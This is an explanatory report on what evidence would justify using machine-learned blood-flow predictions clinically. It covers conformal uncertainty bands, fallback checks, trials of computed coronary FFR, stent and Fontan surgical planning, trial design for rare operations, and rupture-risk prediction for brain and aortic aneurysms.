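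*Enhancing Trustworthiness of Graph Neural Networks with Rank-Based Conformal Training* (2025) gives the general formula for the rank. With 99 calibration patients and a 90 per cent target, the rank is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. A new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it falls among the lowest 90 nine times out of ten. With only five calibration patients, the formula gives 5.4, which rounds up to 6. There is no sixth smallest of five errors, so five patients are too few for a 90 per cent band, which needs at least nine.

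The guarantee is an average over patients like those in the calibration set. It doesn't apply to each individual, and *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) notes that exact coverage for every input is generally impossible without assumptions about the data. For example, if 80 per cent of patients have ordinary aortas and 20 per cent have twisted ones, the band could hold for 98 per cent of the first group and only 58 per cent of the second, and still hold for 90 per cent overall.

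A band's actual coverage also depends on which patients are in the calibration set. Stent and Boullé (2026) prove in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* that, under mild assumptions, this coverage follows a Beta distribution. With 99 calibration patients, the average is 90 per cent and the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so one hospital's band may cover 84 per cent and another's 95 per cent.

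The guarantee no longer holds with a new scanner, because the new patients no longer resemble the old ones. If the scanner doubled the typical error and the errors were normally distributed, the 90 per cent band would contain the true value for about 59 per cent of patients. The procedure would not reveal this until someone made new catheter measurements.

Developers can extend the method to a whole flow field. Stent and Boullé's band contains the true values over a chosen share of the vessel, such as 95 per cent, with a chosen probability. The remaining 5 per cent could be the patch where blood strikes an aneurysm. Developers can also widen the band where several networks disagree. *Randomized neural operator for parametric PDEs with fast training* (2026) combined several networks with conformal prediction and came close to its target coverage on standard test problems, including the Navier–Stokes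 equations.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested conformal bands on a learned predictor of blood flow. The closest work on flow concerns car aerodynamics, and *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) describes the subject as underexplored even there.

### When a check fails

The right fallback depends on which check failed. If the vessel shape is unlike those in the training data, the networks disagree or the residual is large, the hospital can run the reference solver. The solver won't help with a blurred scan or an unknown flow rate, because it would start from the same bad information. In those cases the patient needs a repeat scan, a flow measurement or standard care. For a coronary narrowing, standard care means the pressure wire.

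Engineers outside medicine have automated the handover to the solver. *XRePIT* (2025) checks conservation of mass at every time step its network predicts. When the error crosses a threshold, a conventional solver takes over for a short stretch, the network trains briefly on the new results, and prediction resumes. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) uses the network's prediction only as the solver's starting point, and the solver then runs until the residual is small enough. This is attractive for unfamiliar vessels because a poor prediction makes the solver run longer but doesn't make the result less accurate.

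Stricter checks reject more patients, and the gain shrinks. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have familiar anatomy and 5 per cent of their predictions are seriously wrong, while the other 100 have unfamiliar anatomy and 40 per cent are wrong. A shape check that can't find errors among the familiar patients might perform as follows:

| Check | Familiar patients rejected | Unfamiliar patients rejected | Serious errors among accepted patients |
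|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) |
| Moderate | 45 | 60 | 59 of 895 (6.6%) |
| Strict | 270 | 90 | 36 of 640 (5.5%) |

The strict check excludes 255 more patients than the moderate one and lowers the error rate by about one percentage point. No setting can bring the rate below 5 per cent, because the remaining errors have other causes, such as an incorrect flow rate.

A hospital could also reject any result too close to a treatment threshold. The review *The Contemporary Role of Intracoronary Physiological Assessment* advises against using CT-derived FFR as a rigid yes-or-no test near its cut-off. If a hospital rejected predicted aortic pressure losses within 6 mmHg of a 10 mmHg threshold, every patient with a prediction between 4 and 16 mmHg would need a catheter measurement. Halving the margin would narrow that range to 7–13 mmHg.

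### Rejections and real time

A modest rejection rate is tolerable when a result is needed during a clinic visit. If the pipeline takes 10 minutes and the checks send 8.4 per cent of patients to a solver that needs another four hours, the average wait rises from 10 minutes to about 30, although most patients still wait only 10. In a clinic that sees 24 patients a day, about two would go home without a result.

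During a procedure nobody can wait four hours, but patients the software rejects can be measured with a wire instead. If the software takes t minutes and the wire takes w minutes, the software saves time on average as long as the share of patients it rejects is below 1 − t/w. PUNCH takes about three minutes, so if a wire measurement takes ten, it would save time on average as long as it rejected fewer than 70 per cent of patients. At a 12 per cent rejection rate, the average would be 4.2 minutes per patient.

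Unreliable estimates are a much bigger problem in continuous monitoring. A system that produced one estimate a minute would make 1,440 a day, and at 90 per cent coverage the true value would fall outside the band for an average of 144 of them. These errors wouldn't be spread evenly across patients, because all of one patient's estimates depend on the same outline. If the outline is wrong, nearly every estimate for that patient may be wrong, while another patient's are nearly all right. A patient whose anatomy fails the shape check gets no monitoring.

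Even monitoring by yearly scans would have gaps. If each scan independently had an 8.4 per cent chance of rejection, only 64 per cent of patients would have five usable scans in a row. In practice, rejections would probably cluster in the same patients, such as those with fast heartbeats, who could go years without a usable result.

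## What evidence would justify using predicted flow to plan an operation?

Automatic checks can keep some bad predictions away from a surgeon, but they can't show that the good ones are worth using. To justify planning an operation with predicted flow, a maker has to establish three things:

- Accuracy: the flow predicted for after the procedure matches the flow that doctors then measure.
- Influence: the prediction changes what the doctors do.
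- Benefit: patients treated under the changed plan do better.

Accurate predictions may not change the surgeon's plan, and a changed plan may not help the patient. A planning tool might predict the pressure loss remaining after an aortic repair to within 2 mmHg but not affect the plan, because the surgeon would have chosen the same repair anyway. Or it might change the plan for one patient in four and help none of them, because the repair with better flow takes longer and causes more bleeding.

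### Trials in the coronary arteries

Computed estimates of FFR are the best-tested case. One of them, quantitative flow ratio (QFR), is calculated from angiograms, without a pressure wire. Several studies had found excellent agreement between QFR and wire-measured FFR before the FAVOR III Europe trial compared them as guides to treatment.

The trial randomly assigned 2,000 patients with narrowings of 40 to 90 per cent to assessment by quantitative flow ratio (QFR) or with a wire. In both groups, doctors were to treat narrowings with a value of 0.80 or less. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Functional Diagnostic Accuracy of Quantitative Flow Ratio in Online Assessment* (2024), 6.7 per cent of the QFR group died, had a heart attack or needed an unplanned procedure on an artery within a year, against 4.2 per cent of the wire group. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority,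 meaning that QFR was worse than the wire by no more than a set margin of 3.4 percentage points. The difference was 2.5 points, but its confidence interval reached 4.2, so the trial did not show non-inferiority.

The harm came early, and in the second year the same share of patients in each group, 3.2 per cent, had such an event (Andersen, Holm and colleagues, 2026, *Quantitative flow ratio versus fractional flow reserve*).

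Two trials published in March 2026 had better results with other companies' software. ALL-RISE compared FFRangio with pressure wires in 1,930 patients and found event rates of 6.9 and 7.1 per cent respectively (American College of Cardiology, *ALL-RISE*, 2026). FAST III compared an index called vessel FFR with the wire in 2,211 patients. Daemen, van der Eijk and colleagues (2026), in *Angiography-Based Physiology to Guide Coronary Revascularization*, found an event rate of 7.5 per cent in both groups. The confidence interval allows for up to about 2.2 extra events per 100 patients with the software, within the trial's margin of 3.0.

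Computed indices look better when compared with a doctor's visual reading of the angiogram. AIR-STEMI enrolled 1,823 people who had just had a major heart attack and had narrowings in other arteries. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports that doctors using the computed index treated 51.9 per cent of these arteries, while doctors treating every narrowing that looked like 50 per cent or more treated 94.9 per cent. The computed-index group had fewer events. However, a central laboratory did all the calculations, so the trial doesn't show how well local staff would do them.

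| Trial | Computed index compared with | Events with the index | Events with the comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVOR III Europe | Pressure wire | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| ALL-RISE | Pressure wire | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| FAST III | Pressure wire | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| AIR-STEMI | Visual reading | 8.9% | 13.7% |

The first three rows cover one year and the last a median of 17.9 months, and the trials defined events differently.

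It isn't clear that accurate flow estimates produced the gain in AIR-STEMI. FLOWER-MI, an earlier trial in similar patients, compared the pressure wire itself with visual reading. NEJM Clinician reports event rates of 5.5 per cent and 4.2 per cent respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the wire measurement did not clearly help such patients, software that estimates it may have helped partly for another reason, such as its use in choosing which segment to stent.

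CT-derived FFR is used instead to decide who needs a catheter examination at all. The NXT trial had already shown good accuracy against the pressure wire. The FUSION trial then randomly assigned 528 Dutch patients with a narrowing of 50 to 90 per cent on CT to care with or without CT-derived FFR. AJMC's *FFRCT Helps Cut Unnecessary Heart Angiograms by 44%* (2026) reports that, within a year, 22 per cent of the CT-derived FFR group had a catheter examination that found no significant blockage, against 39 per cent under usual care. About one in five patients in each group had a stent or bypass. Quality of life and serious events were similar, though the trial was too small to compare events properly. Average costs were slightly higher with the software (€3,842 against €3,415).

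The software clearly influenced care, and the benefit was fewer needless invasive tests, which is worthwhile but a smaller benefit than fewer heart attacks. In two earlier trials, FORECAST and PRECISE, selective use of CT-derived FFR within a wider testing pathway also spared people catheter examinations, without any demonstrated fall in deaths or heart attacks.

The trial closest to a test of a learned predictor evaluated CT-derived FFR that a hospital calculated on site with machine learning. CRTonline reports that fewer patients had a catheter examination they didn't need, but more had stents or bypasses, and neither symptoms nor quality of life improved.

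### How an accurate index can lead to worse treatment

Researchers usually judge an index by its correlation with the wire, but a constant error doesn't affect correlation. Suppose the wire values of 1,000 narrowings follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.09. About 330 are at or below the cut-off of 0.80. An index that always reads 0.03 too low correlates perfectly with the wire, yet it puts about 460 at or below the cut-off. About 130 more patients would therefore get a stent than if doctors had used the wire.

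Something similar may have happened in FAVOR III Europe, where the median value was 0.81 with QFR and 0.84 with the wire. Doctors treated at least one narrowing in 54.4 per cent of the QFR group and 45.8 per cent of the wire group, and implanted 823 stents in the QFR group and 650 in the wire group. The error was concentrated in the circumflex artery, which runs around the left side of the heart, where 37.2 per cent of narrowings were significant by QFR and only 15.4 per cent by the wire. Earlier accuracy studies had not described this, and an average over all arteries would tend to hide it.

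Overtreatment probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups in FAVOR III Europe. In ALL-RISE, doctors using the software also treated more narrowings, 44.3 per cent against 35.4, according to the American College of Cardiology, and their patients did no worse in the first year. In FAVOR III Europe, the procedures caused ten heart attacks in the QFR group and seven in the wire group, and that difference accounts for a small part of the gap.

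Chance may also have contributed. The groups guided by software had similar event rates in all three wire trials (6.7, 6.9 and 7.5 per cent), but the wire group's rate was 4.2 per cent in FAVOR III Europe, against 7.1 and 7.5 per cent in the others. The trials differed in their patients and definitions, so this comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to treat the 2.5-point difference in FAVOR III Europe as the exact effect of using QFR. Whatever the cause, nobody could have predicted that trial's result, or that of ALL-RISE, from the accuracy studies.

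### Predicting the result of a stent

The indices in those trials described the artery's existing state, whereas a planning tool has to predict its state after treatment. Coronary stenting offers the best test of such predictions because a pressure wire can measure the result minutes later.

The FDA's summary of HeartFlow's Planner contains no such check, but *Clinical Validation of a Virtual Planner for Coronary Interventions* (Sonck, Nagumo and colleagues, 2022) reports one from five centres. The analysts widened each artery on the CT model without seeing the pressure measurements. In 120 patients, the predicted FFR after stenting averaged 0.86 and the measured FFR averaged 0.88. The differences between the two had a standard deviation of 0.07.

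The paper calls this accurate and precise, which is generous. The measured values had a standard deviation of only 0.06 because most stents work, so predicting 0.88 for every patient would have given a smaller typical error than the software did. The same problem affects the yes-or-no result. The planner was right 83 per cent of the time about whether FFR would stay at 0.80 or below, but only 12 per cent of patients ended there, so predicting success for everyone would have been right 88 per cent of the time. That forecast would never warn a doctor about a poor result, which a planner must be able to do to be useful. The published standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.3 between predicted and measured values, though rounding leaves a wide range around that figure.

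The planner's predictions for separate parts of the artery were also less accurate than its prediction of the total. On average, it predicted a loss of 0.05 FFR units upstream of the stent, where the wire measured 0.01, and 0.03 across the stent, where the wire measured 0.05. These errors partly cancel in the total, but a doctor deciding where to place a stent needs to know where the pressure is lost.

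Other designs may do better. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary Angiography-Based Vessel Fractional Flow Reserve (vFFR) Virtual Stenting* reports a correlation of 0.84 across 81 measurements for predictions made from angiograms taken before treatment. The study was retrospective and included patients from only one hospital.

The best evidence that predicted flow changes cardiologists' plans is the AQVA trial, reported in *QFR-Based Virtual PCI or Conventional Angiography to Guide PCI* (Biscaglia, Verardi and colleagues, 2023). In the virtual-stenting group, the cardiologist wrote down a plan based on the angiogram, then tried out stents on the QFR model. The plan changed in 26 per cent of cases, two-thirds of the time to leave a narrowing alone and otherwise to treat one that had looked harmless. After the procedure, 6.6 per cent of arteries in this group had a QFR below 0.90, against 15.1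 per cent with ordinary planning.

That outcome is measured with QFR, which also guided the plan. If QFR is wrong for a certain kind of artery, it will be wrong both when the doctor plans the stent and when the laboratory scores the result. The laboratory staff did not know which group each patient was in, which removes human bias but does not correct this error.

Even measuring pressure directly may not improve the result of an operation. *Post-stenting fractional flow reserve vs coronary angiography* reports the TARGET-FFR trial, in which doctors placed stents in 260 patients and then measured FFR with a wire. In half the patients, a low reading could prompt further treatment, and 30.5 per cent of that group received some. The share of patients who reached an FFR of 0.90 was 10 percentage points higher than in the control group, but the confidence interval ran from −1.8 to 21.9, which includes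 zero. Many arteries are diseased along their whole length, and a stent can't correct that even when the doctor knows the pressure accurately.

Trials with clinical outcomes are under way, including P4, which compares stenting planned from CT with stenting guided by ultrasound inside the artery. PlainTrial lists 1,090 participants and an estimated completion date of October 2026. The CT package includes HeartFlow's Planner, but according to the Health Research Authority's *P4-study v1.0*, it also includes other information from the scan and a live three-dimensional map of the arteries. A good result would therefore support the package as a whole, but it would not show that predicted flow was the useful part.

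### Single-ventricle hearts, bypasses and valves

Some children are born with a heart that has only one working pumping chamber. In the Fontan operation, surgeons connect the body's main veins directly to the lung arteries, so that blood flows through the lungs without a chamber to pump it there. Blood from the liver carries a substance the lungs need, and a lung that gets too little can develop abnormal vessels that let blood pass without picking up oxygen. Surgeons therefore want to know how a new connection will divide the liver's blood between the lungs.

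*Improvement of computational fluid dynamics simulations of flow in patients* compares simulated flow with flow measured by MRI. The simulated share of flow to the left lung differed from the measured share by an average of 2.3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.1. Six patients had extra vessels that carried blood from the aorta to the lungs. Adding those vessels to the model reduced the average error for these patients from 9.0 points to 4.2.

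Two of the team's patients show what planning with predicted flow might offer. One received a stent. The simulation put the left lung's share of flow at 32.3 per cent before the procedure and 33.9 per cent after, while MRI gave 30.2 and 32.1 per cent. The other had an operation to replace the connection with a Y-shaped graft, so that liver blood would reach both lungs, but all of it went to the left lung, both in the simulation and on MRI. The team says that surgeons would not have operated had they known the prediction. However, the team is describing what modelling could have done, and a correct prediction of a known failure is weaker evidence than one recorded in advance.

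Simulation can help a surgeon choose an operation only when more than one is feasible. *Virtual treatment planning in three patients with univentricular physiology* describes a patient with only one feasible operation. A simulation before surgery predicted that it would send just 5 per cent of the liver blood to the left lung. The doctors went ahead anyway because the patient was very ill and had no other option.

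There is less evidence for learned models that predict flow after surgery. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of 3D Cardiovascular hemodynamics before and after coronary artery bypass surgery*, used CT scans of 110 patients, added bypass grafts on the computer and trained a network on flow simulated by a solver. The network takes a second, compared with ten minutes for the solver. For FFR before surgery, 97 of 100 test results were within about 0.09 of the solver's. The solver also simulated the flow "after surgery", and the study includes no measurements from real operations.

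Valve planning is at a similar stage. Before doctors replace a narrowed aortic valve through a catheter, a model can estimate the leak around the new valve at several sizes and depths. *Artificial Intelligence in Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* (Benjamin and Rabbat, 2024) explains that models of valve mechanics alone ignore blood flow, and models that combine the two are too slow for clinical use. One network in the review was more than 2,500 times faster than CFD, but it predicted simplified two-dimensional flow in computer-generated anatomies. The review concludes that such models are not ready for routine use. HEARTguide, the FDA-authorised implant simulator, does not predict flow.

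### The anatomy does not exist yet

A diagnostic tool starts from a scan of the vessel it describes, but a planning tool must predict flow through a shape the surgeon has yet to create. Sonck and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by giving the planning tool the stent's actual position. Even so, the narrowest opening inside the stent ranged from 1.7 square millimetres smaller than predicted to 3.0 larger, for an average opening of 5.6. If the predicted opening were 5.0 and the real one 3.3, the friction loss across that stretch would be 2.3 times the predicted value at the same flow. A hand-sewn repair of a child's aorta probably varies more than a factory-made stent.

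An operation also changes the boundary conditions. Opening a narrowed artery lets more blood through, so a model that keeps the old flow rate will predict too small a pressure loss. HeartFlow's Planner recalculates the flow for this reason. The body also adapts over months. *In vivo hepatic flow distribution by computational fluid dynamics* (Frieberg, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2023), a study of 18 Fontan patients, describes how a lung deprived of liver blood can lose resistance as abnormal vessels form. Suppose both lungs have equal resistance after surgery and each receives half the flow, as predicted. If the resistance of one lung then falls by 30 per cent over a year, its share rises to 59 per cent, and the prediction is 9 percentage points too low for that lung.

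The claim therefore has to state when the measurement is taken. Predicting the pressure loss measured on the operating table is different from predicting the loss measured at a one-year check-up.

### Three stages of evidence

The maker should begin with a blinded comparison of the software's predictions with measurements taken after surgery. Before each operation, the team freezes the software, records the surgeon's plan and stores the predicted flow where nobody involved in the patient's care can see it. At a fixed time afterwards, someone who doesn't know the prediction measures the flow or pressure. The team then scans the finished repair and runs the software again on that shape. If the second prediction is right and the first was wrong, the flow model is sound and the error came from wrongly predicting the shape of the repair.

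The report should include a simple baseline, such as the surgeon's own estimate or the average result of that operation, since the P3 study by Sonck and colleagues shows how well an average can do. It also has to acknowledge that no such study can measure the flow that the rejected options would have produced, because each patient has only one operation. A physical model can partly fill this gap. For *A novel Fontan Y-graft for interrupted inferior vena cava and azygos continuation*, engineers printed one planned connection, pumped fluid through it and found that the simulation was within 10 per cent of the measurements. They could test the rejected designs the same way.

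The next step is a silent trial, in which the software runs on every suitable patient as they arrive but the treating doctors never see the output. This shows how many scans the software rejects and whether results arrive in time. A separate panel of surgeons can review each case with and without the prediction and say whether they would change the plan. Their answers help estimate how much the software would influence planning, without affecting any patient's care.

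Only a randomised comparison can then show benefit. The protocol must name the outcomes in advance, and they must be measured independently of the planner. For a narrowed aorta, they might be death, stroke, another procedure within two years, and a pressure loss above 10 mmHg measured by catheter. Partial blinding is possible. In FAVOR III China, which compared QFR with visual reading in 3,847 patients, all patients wore headphones playing music and waited ten minutes for a real or sham calculation, according to *Virtual Hemodynamic Assessment of Coronary Lesions*.

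The silent trial can make the randomised trial much smaller. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients need another procedure under the usual plan. Suppose also that the software changes the plan for 26 per cent of patients, as in AQVA, and that the new plan reduces their rate to 7 per cent. If the trial randomises everyone, the overall rates are 10 and 9.2 per cent, and the trial needs about 45,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If a panel first identifies the patients whose plan would change and the trial randomises only them, it needs about 2,700 patients, and finding them requires running the software on about 10,400.

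### Operations too rare for a trial

Surgeons who repair complex heart defects can object that a trial could never recruit even 2,700 patients. If ten hospitals each performed 15 suitable operations a year and every family agreed to take part, the software would change the plan for about 39 patients a year. The trial would last almost 70 years, and both the software and the surgery would be obsolete long before it ended. The patients also differ so much that an average result might not apply to the next child. Surgeons can also object on ethical grounds that none of them could in good conscience randomly assign a child to a graft that a simulation shows will send no liver blood to one lung.

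A trial needs far fewer patients if, instead of death or reoperation, it tracks a quantity that doctors can measure in every patient, such as each lung's share of liver blood on MRI six months after surgery. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 126 patients, which ten hospitals could enroll in a little over three years. Such a trial would show whether planning improves flow, but not whether better flow leads to a longer or healthier life.

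The ethical objection to randomising assumes that the prediction is reliable, which is in doubt. Experts have been confident too early before. European guidelines strongly recommended QFR in 2024, based on FAVOR III China, and FAVOR III Europe reported its results the same year. Where surgeons already disagree about two repairs, randomising patients between the usual plan and the software's plan withholds nothing known to be better.

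The objection is strongest where the predicted difference is extreme, as with the Y-graft that sent all the liver blood to one lung. In such cases, a series of predictions recorded before surgery and confirmed afterwards could be convincing without a control group. When the predicted differences are smaller and no trial is possible, the maker can still claim that the software predicts flow within a stated error, but not that planning with it improves the operation.

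## What evidence would justify using predicted flow to judge rupture risk?

A forecast of rupture takes years of follow-up to check, unlike a prediction about a stent. To justify such a forecast, a maker would have to show that flow computed before any rupture identifies the aneurysms that later rupture, and does so better than the simple measures doctors already use. Nobody has shown this for a learned flow predictor.

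### How doctors judge the risk now

Doctors judge the rupture risk of abdominal aortic aneurysms mainly by diameter. The European Society for Vascular Surgery guideline (ESVS, 2024) advises against planned repair below 55 mm in men and 50 mm in women. Four randomised trials support the men's threshold, but they showed only that early repair of smaller aneurysms isn't worthwhile. They support repair above 55 mm indirectly at best, so the society downgraded its advice to operate there. The evidence for women is weaker still. A woman with a 42 mm aneurysm has about the same risk of rupture as a man with a 55 mm one, but she is more likely to die from the repair.

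Below the threshold, rupture is very rare. *Safety of Men With Small and Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance* (Oliver-Williams, Sweeting and colleagues, 2019) reports 31 ruptures, 29 of them fatal, among 18,652 men in the English screening programme followed for a total of 50,103 person-years. Even at 5.0 to 5.4 cm, the rate was 0.40 per cent a year. Above the threshold, the estimates conflict. ESVS cites an older pooled rate of 3.5 per cent a year for aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.0 cm, and a newer registry in which 2.2 per cent ruptured over three years.

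Diameter is also an imperfect guide for the individual patient. *Towards Personalised Assessment of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Structural Integrity* cites autopsies in which about 13 per cent of aneurysms of 5 cm or less had ruptured, while 60 per cent of larger ones may have been intact. Autopsies over-represent sudden deaths, so the 13 per cent figure doesn't apply to living patients. Measurement adds further error. ESVS reports that CT gave diameters 4.2 mm larger on average than ultrasound, and that the share of patients who qualified for repair ranged from 5 to 24 per cent across three radiologists' measurements.

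For brain aneurysms, the usual tool is PHASES, the six-factor score described earlier. It comes from six cohorts with 8,382 patients. *Prevalence, predictors and prognosis of incidental intracranial aneurysms* reproduces its predictions, such as a five-year rupture risk of 1.7 per cent for a score of 6.

Hall, Ewbank and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Rupture Risk of Intracranial Aneurysms*, consider the PHASES score the most balanced estimate available but find serious weaknesses in its data. Except in one small Finnish study, average follow-up was 1.7 to 4.1 years, whereas a patient diagnosed in their fifties may live another thirty. For the lowest-risk group, the confidence interval for rupture risk is 0.1 to 1.5 per cent over five years, which becomes 0.6 to 9 per cent when extended to thirty. PHASES also adds points for being Finnish or Japanese. But the Finnish doctors treated the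 fewest patients, and the treatment rate alone accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in rupture risk across the studies. The "population" factor may therefore partly reflect how many dangerous aneurysms had already been treated.

The PHASES risk score had an area under the curve of 0.82 on its original data and did worse on other data, according to *Computational fluid dynamics and shape analysis enhance aneurysm rupture risk stratification*. *Unruptured Intracranial Aneurysm Risk Scores Underperform in Predicting Subsequent Rupture* found no significant difference in score between ruptured and unruptured aneurysms at one centre.

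Even a perfectly calibrated score would give a low risk to many aneurysms that later burst, so the cases of this kind that critics cite do not show that a score is miscalibrated. In the population study that reproduces the PHASES table, 91 of 103 aneurysms had a predicted five-year risk below 2 per cent. If every prediction were exactly right, those 91 would still account for about 69 per cent of the expected ruptures, because there are so many of them. ESVS makes the same point about small aortic aneurysms, which account for 8 to 10 per cent of operations for rupture. A new tool should therefore be judged on whether it can find the few dangerous aneurysms within the large low-risk group.

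### Brain aneurysms: high shear or low?

Many studies have found different flow in ruptured and unruptured brain aneurysms, but they disagree about the direction of the difference. *Association of wall shear stress with intracranial aneurysm rupture* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) pooled 22 simulation studies with 1,257 patients. Low wall shear stress, defined as 0 to 1.5 pascals, was more common in ruptured aneurysms (odds ratio 2.17). By contrast, *Understanding the Role of Hemodynamics* describes 26 aneurysms of one artery at the front of the brain. Their peak shear stress was on average more than twice as high in the ruptured group.

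Part of the dispute may arise because researchers look at different parts of the aneurysm. A jet of blood can strike hard near the neck while blood drifts slowly through the dome, so one aneurysm can have both a high peak shear stress and a low average. But the proposed thresholds also conflict. Fan and colleagues cite evidence that rupture risk rises once shear stress exceeds 12.3 dynes per square centimetre (1.23 pascals). An aneurysm at 1.4 pascals would be dangerously low by one definition and dangerously high by the other.

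A cut-off from one laboratory is also hard to apply in another. *Analysis of Morphological-Hemodynamic Risk Factors for Aneurysm Rupture* reports an average shear stress of 0.73 pascals in its ruptured aneurysms and 1.17 in its unruptured ones. An earlier study that it cites found 0.33 and 0.68. Both studies found lower shear stress in ruptured aneurysms, but the ruptured group in the first had a higher average than the unruptured group in the second. With a cut-off of 1.5 pascals, four of the five MATCH aneurysms would be in the low group based on the averages that Garnier and colleagues computed, and none would be based on the medians from Voß and colleagues.

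Low shear stress could be partly a stand-in for aneurysm size. Fan and colleagues note that blood moves more slowly, and shear stress is lower, in aneurysms with larger domes. Larger aneurysms also rupture more often.

*Morphological and Hemodynamic Changes during Cerebral Aneurysm Growth* describes a blind challenge in which 17 groups received images of five aneurysms from one patient and had to say which had ruptured, using any flow or shape measure they liked. Four groups chose correctly, about as many as the three or four expected from random guessing.

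### What goes wrong when researchers start from ruptured aneurysms

Most of this evidence compares aneurysms that have burst with others that haven't. Bursting can change an aneurysm's shape, and shape largely determines the computed flow. *A model with multiple intracranial aneurysms* suggests that this could explain the opposing findings, because a simulation of the altered shape may not show the flow before the rupture. The studies also underrepresent people who die before reaching hospital, because few of them have a detailed scan.

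The unruptured group is skewed because surgeons treat the aneurysms that worry them most, which takes those aneurysms out of the group. In the International Study of Unruptured Intracranial Aneurysms, published in 2003, doctors treated 71 per cent of the 4,060 patients they first evaluated, including 534 who were initially observed. Hall and colleagues think this probably lowered the study's reported rupture rate.

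Treatment can also make a good predictor look poor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 aneurysms have a dangerous flow pattern and a 5 per cent chance of rupture each year, while the other 900 have a 0.5 per cent chance. Without treatment, about 9.5 would rupture in a year, and 5 of those (53 per cent) would have the dangerous pattern. If surgeons had already repaired 80 of the dangerous ones because they looked irregular, about 5.5 of the untreated aneurysms would rupture at the same risks, and only 1 of those (18 per cent) would have the pattern.

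A better study design starts with scans taken before an aneurysm ruptures or grows further. In the systematic review by Arend and colleagues, five of the seven clinical studies relied on whether the aneurysm had already ruptured when it was imaged. One of the other two followed untreated aneurysms, but it predicted growth from the shape of 44 of them and did not use flow.

### Aortic aneurysms: a different kind of stress

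Researchers have come closer to forecasting rupture in the aorta, but mostly with wall stress, the tension inside the wall as blood pressure stretches it. Wall shear stress is the friction of blood against the wall. In a simple tube, wall stress equals pressure times radius divided by wall thickness, so at 120 mmHg an aorta 50 mm wide with a 2 mm wall has a wall stress of about 200,000 pascals. The wall shear stress in the same aorta may be less than one pascal.

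Engineers can calculate the wall stress in an abdominal aneurysm from its shape and a cuff blood pressure reading. Flow changes the pressure inside the aneurysm by only a few mmHg, so predicting it would barely change the calculated stress.

Siika, Talvitie and colleagues (2024), in *Peak wall rupture index is associated with risk of rupture*, identified 67 patients, from 363 with ruptured aortic aneurysms, who had a suitable CT scan before the rupture. They calculated the peak wall stress and the peak wall rupture index, which is the highest ratio of stress to estimated wall strength. For aneurysms under 70 mm, each additional percentage point of the index was associated with a 5 per cent higher hazard of rupture after adjustment for diameter, so an index ten points higher would correspond to about 1.6 times the hazard. Wall stress alone was not significantly associated with rupture after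 adjustment for diameter.

Adding the index to diameter improved prediction of rupture within a year only slightly, raising the AUC from 0.696 to 0.724. At the threshold needed to catch every one of those ruptures, specificity was lower with the index, falling from 29 to 16 per cent. All the patients in the main analysis eventually had a rupture, so the analysis mainly shows how soon an aneurysm ruptures, not whether it will.

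Singh, Moxon and colleagues (2023), in *Association between aortic peak wall stress and rupture index*, followed 210 people with small aneurysms for a median of two years. A higher rupture index predicted more events even after adjustment for diameter, but 43 of the 45 events were repairs and only two were ruptures. Surgeons decide when to repair an aneurysm largely by its diameter, so the index mostly predicted who would reach the operating threshold.

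The evidence on blood flow is thinner. *Integrated Assessment of Wall Shear Stress‐Related Hemodynamic Parameters in Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms* simulated flow around the rupture sites of 22 aneurysms. This may help show where an aorta ruptures, but the study had no intact aneurysms for comparison, so it can't show which aortas will rupture. Fan and colleagues cite cohorts in which aneurysms grew by more than 0.8 mm a year in patients with persistent shear stress below 0.4 pascals. Suh and colleagues used the same cut-off to define low shear, and their learned predictor missed most of the low-shear wall.

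### What a flagged aneurysm means

Even a fairly accurate tool gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 aneurysms (1 per cent) will rupture within a year, and a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80 per cent each, which is better than anything above has established. The tool flags 8 of the 10 that will rupture and 198 (20 per cent) of the 990 that won't. So 8 of the 206 flagged aneurysms, or 3.9 per cent, rupture, compared with 2 of the 794 it clears, or 0.25 per cent.

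The same tool gives different answers at other rupture rates:

| Ruptures in a year per 1,000 aneurysms | Ruptures flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged aneurysm ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (men with aortas of 5.0–5.4 cm) | 3 | 199 | 1.6% |
| 10 (a little above the pooled figure for brain aneurysms) | 8 | 198 | 3.9% |
| 40 (older estimates for aortas of 61–70 mm) | 32 | 192 | 14.3% |

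Whether a 3.9 per cent annual risk of rupture justifies surgery depends on how risky the surgery is. *Risk of Aneurysm Rupture (ROAR) study*, the protocol of a large British cohort, puts the risk of complications from preventive treatment of a brain aneurysm at 5 per cent or more. Treating all 206 patients would harm about 10 people to prevent at most 8 ruptures that year. But a rupture is usually worse than a complication, since it kills more than half of patients, and a repair protects for longer than a year. If the risk stayed at 3.9 per cent annually, about 37 of the 206 aneurysms would rupture within five years, and treatment would look much better. However, Hall and colleagues found that the risk seemed steady in two short studies and seemed to fall over time in two others.

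For aortic aneurysms, ESVS gives a death rate of 1.4 per cent for stent-graft repair and 4.2 per cent for open surgery. In men just below the threshold, repairing the 202 flagged aneurysms with stent grafts would cause about three deaths and prevent about three ruptures in the first year. These estimates assume average surgical risk, but many of the flagged patients are old and have heart disease.

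In the 1,000-patient example, the tool can change a decision only if the doctor and patient's threshold for choosing repair is an annual rupture risk between 0.25 and 3.9 per cent. If their threshold is 5 per cent, even a flagged patient's risk is too low for repair. If it is 0.2 per cent, they would repair every aneurysm, whether or not the tool flagged it.

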